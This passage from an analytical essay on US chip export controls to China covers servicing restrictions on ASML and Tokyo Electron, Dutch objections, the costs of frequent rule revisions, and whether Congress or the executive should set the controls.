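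Countrywide controls would close the route by which SiEn and Pensun bought tools that later went to SMIC. Servicing matters because advanced machines need constant maintenance. American companies are not allowed to service them in China's most advanced factories, but ChinaTalk reports that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

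ChinaTalk is doubtful about the provision, because most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories, and Chinese suppliers could replace some of the parts. Lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running. According to Faisal, negotiators have since softened the provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines.

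The Dutch government objects to the bill because it believes countries should decide their own export controls. A similar dispute arose in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration gave up within months. ChinaTalk considers the danger smaller now, because the United States has been negotiating with both countries for years and chip equipment is less vital to them than energy was. But the companies have a lot of revenue at stake. China provided about 30% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

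To save time, CSIS prefers that small groups of allies agree on controls without waiting for every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia. The United States and some partners began doing this in 2024. The method depends on trust, which CSIS says Washington damaged by trading away controls it had described as essential.

### The cost of changing the rules often

Every revision costs exporters money, even if it barely changes what they may sell. They have to reclassify products, retrain staff and check contracts again, and small companies have fewer people to do it. Revisions also create new gaps, as happened when BIS moved the ultimate-parent test.

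Uncertainty about future rules may cost exporters more than the paperwork does. A foreign buyer who expects new restrictions every six months has a reason to choose a supplier that the US government can't cut off. In CSIS's survey, companies said they had already lost customers to foreign competitors because of licensing delays. According to Baker Botts' *America First for AI Chips*, opponents of the GAIN AI Act made the related argument that strict controls alienate partners and push them towards Chinese technology.

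Supporters of broader rules can reply that most of these costs come from changing the rules repeatedly. If in October 2022 BIS had covered every chip that calculates as fast as an A100, and a year later had added chips with fast memory, it would not have needed separate action against the A800, the H800 or the H20. Nvidia would have known early that it could not sell them, and would not have been left with billions of dollars' worth of unsold H20s.

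That reply works well for compliance costs and drafting errors, but less well for Chinese competition. A broad rule takes away more American sales from the first day, and Huawei gains those customers sooner. It is also more likely to restrict something harmless, so officials will need to narrow it later, which they can also be slow to do, as the MTOPS limits show. For AI chips going to China, a limit that is somewhat too strict seems the less harmful mistake, because an exporter who loses sales will complain at once, while a company that benefits from a gap has an incentive to keep quiet.

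### When the delay is a choice

Faster procedures do little if the government wants to wait. Better forecasts would not have kept the Affiliates Rule in force, and more staff would not have stopped H20 sales after the dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

A statute would limit the government's freedom to reopen a gap. ChinaTalk argues that this limit could even help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that only Congress can change the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads economic negotiations with China, thanked Congress for another China bill for this reason, saying it was useful to be able to "refer things to the Hill".

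The same limit would stop a president from making a good bargain. If Congress had put the Affiliates Rule into law, the administration could not have suspended it in exchange for rare earths in 2025. Beijing may also retaliate whichever branch of government is responsible.

Congress also cannot make officials enforce a law vigorously. BIS would still decide which chips count as functionally equivalent, which companies to investigate and how strictly to read the servicing rules. BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule on the books for 18 months without enforcing it. Ignoring a statute would be harder, because Congress could hold hearings and block other business until officials complied, but those steps also take time.
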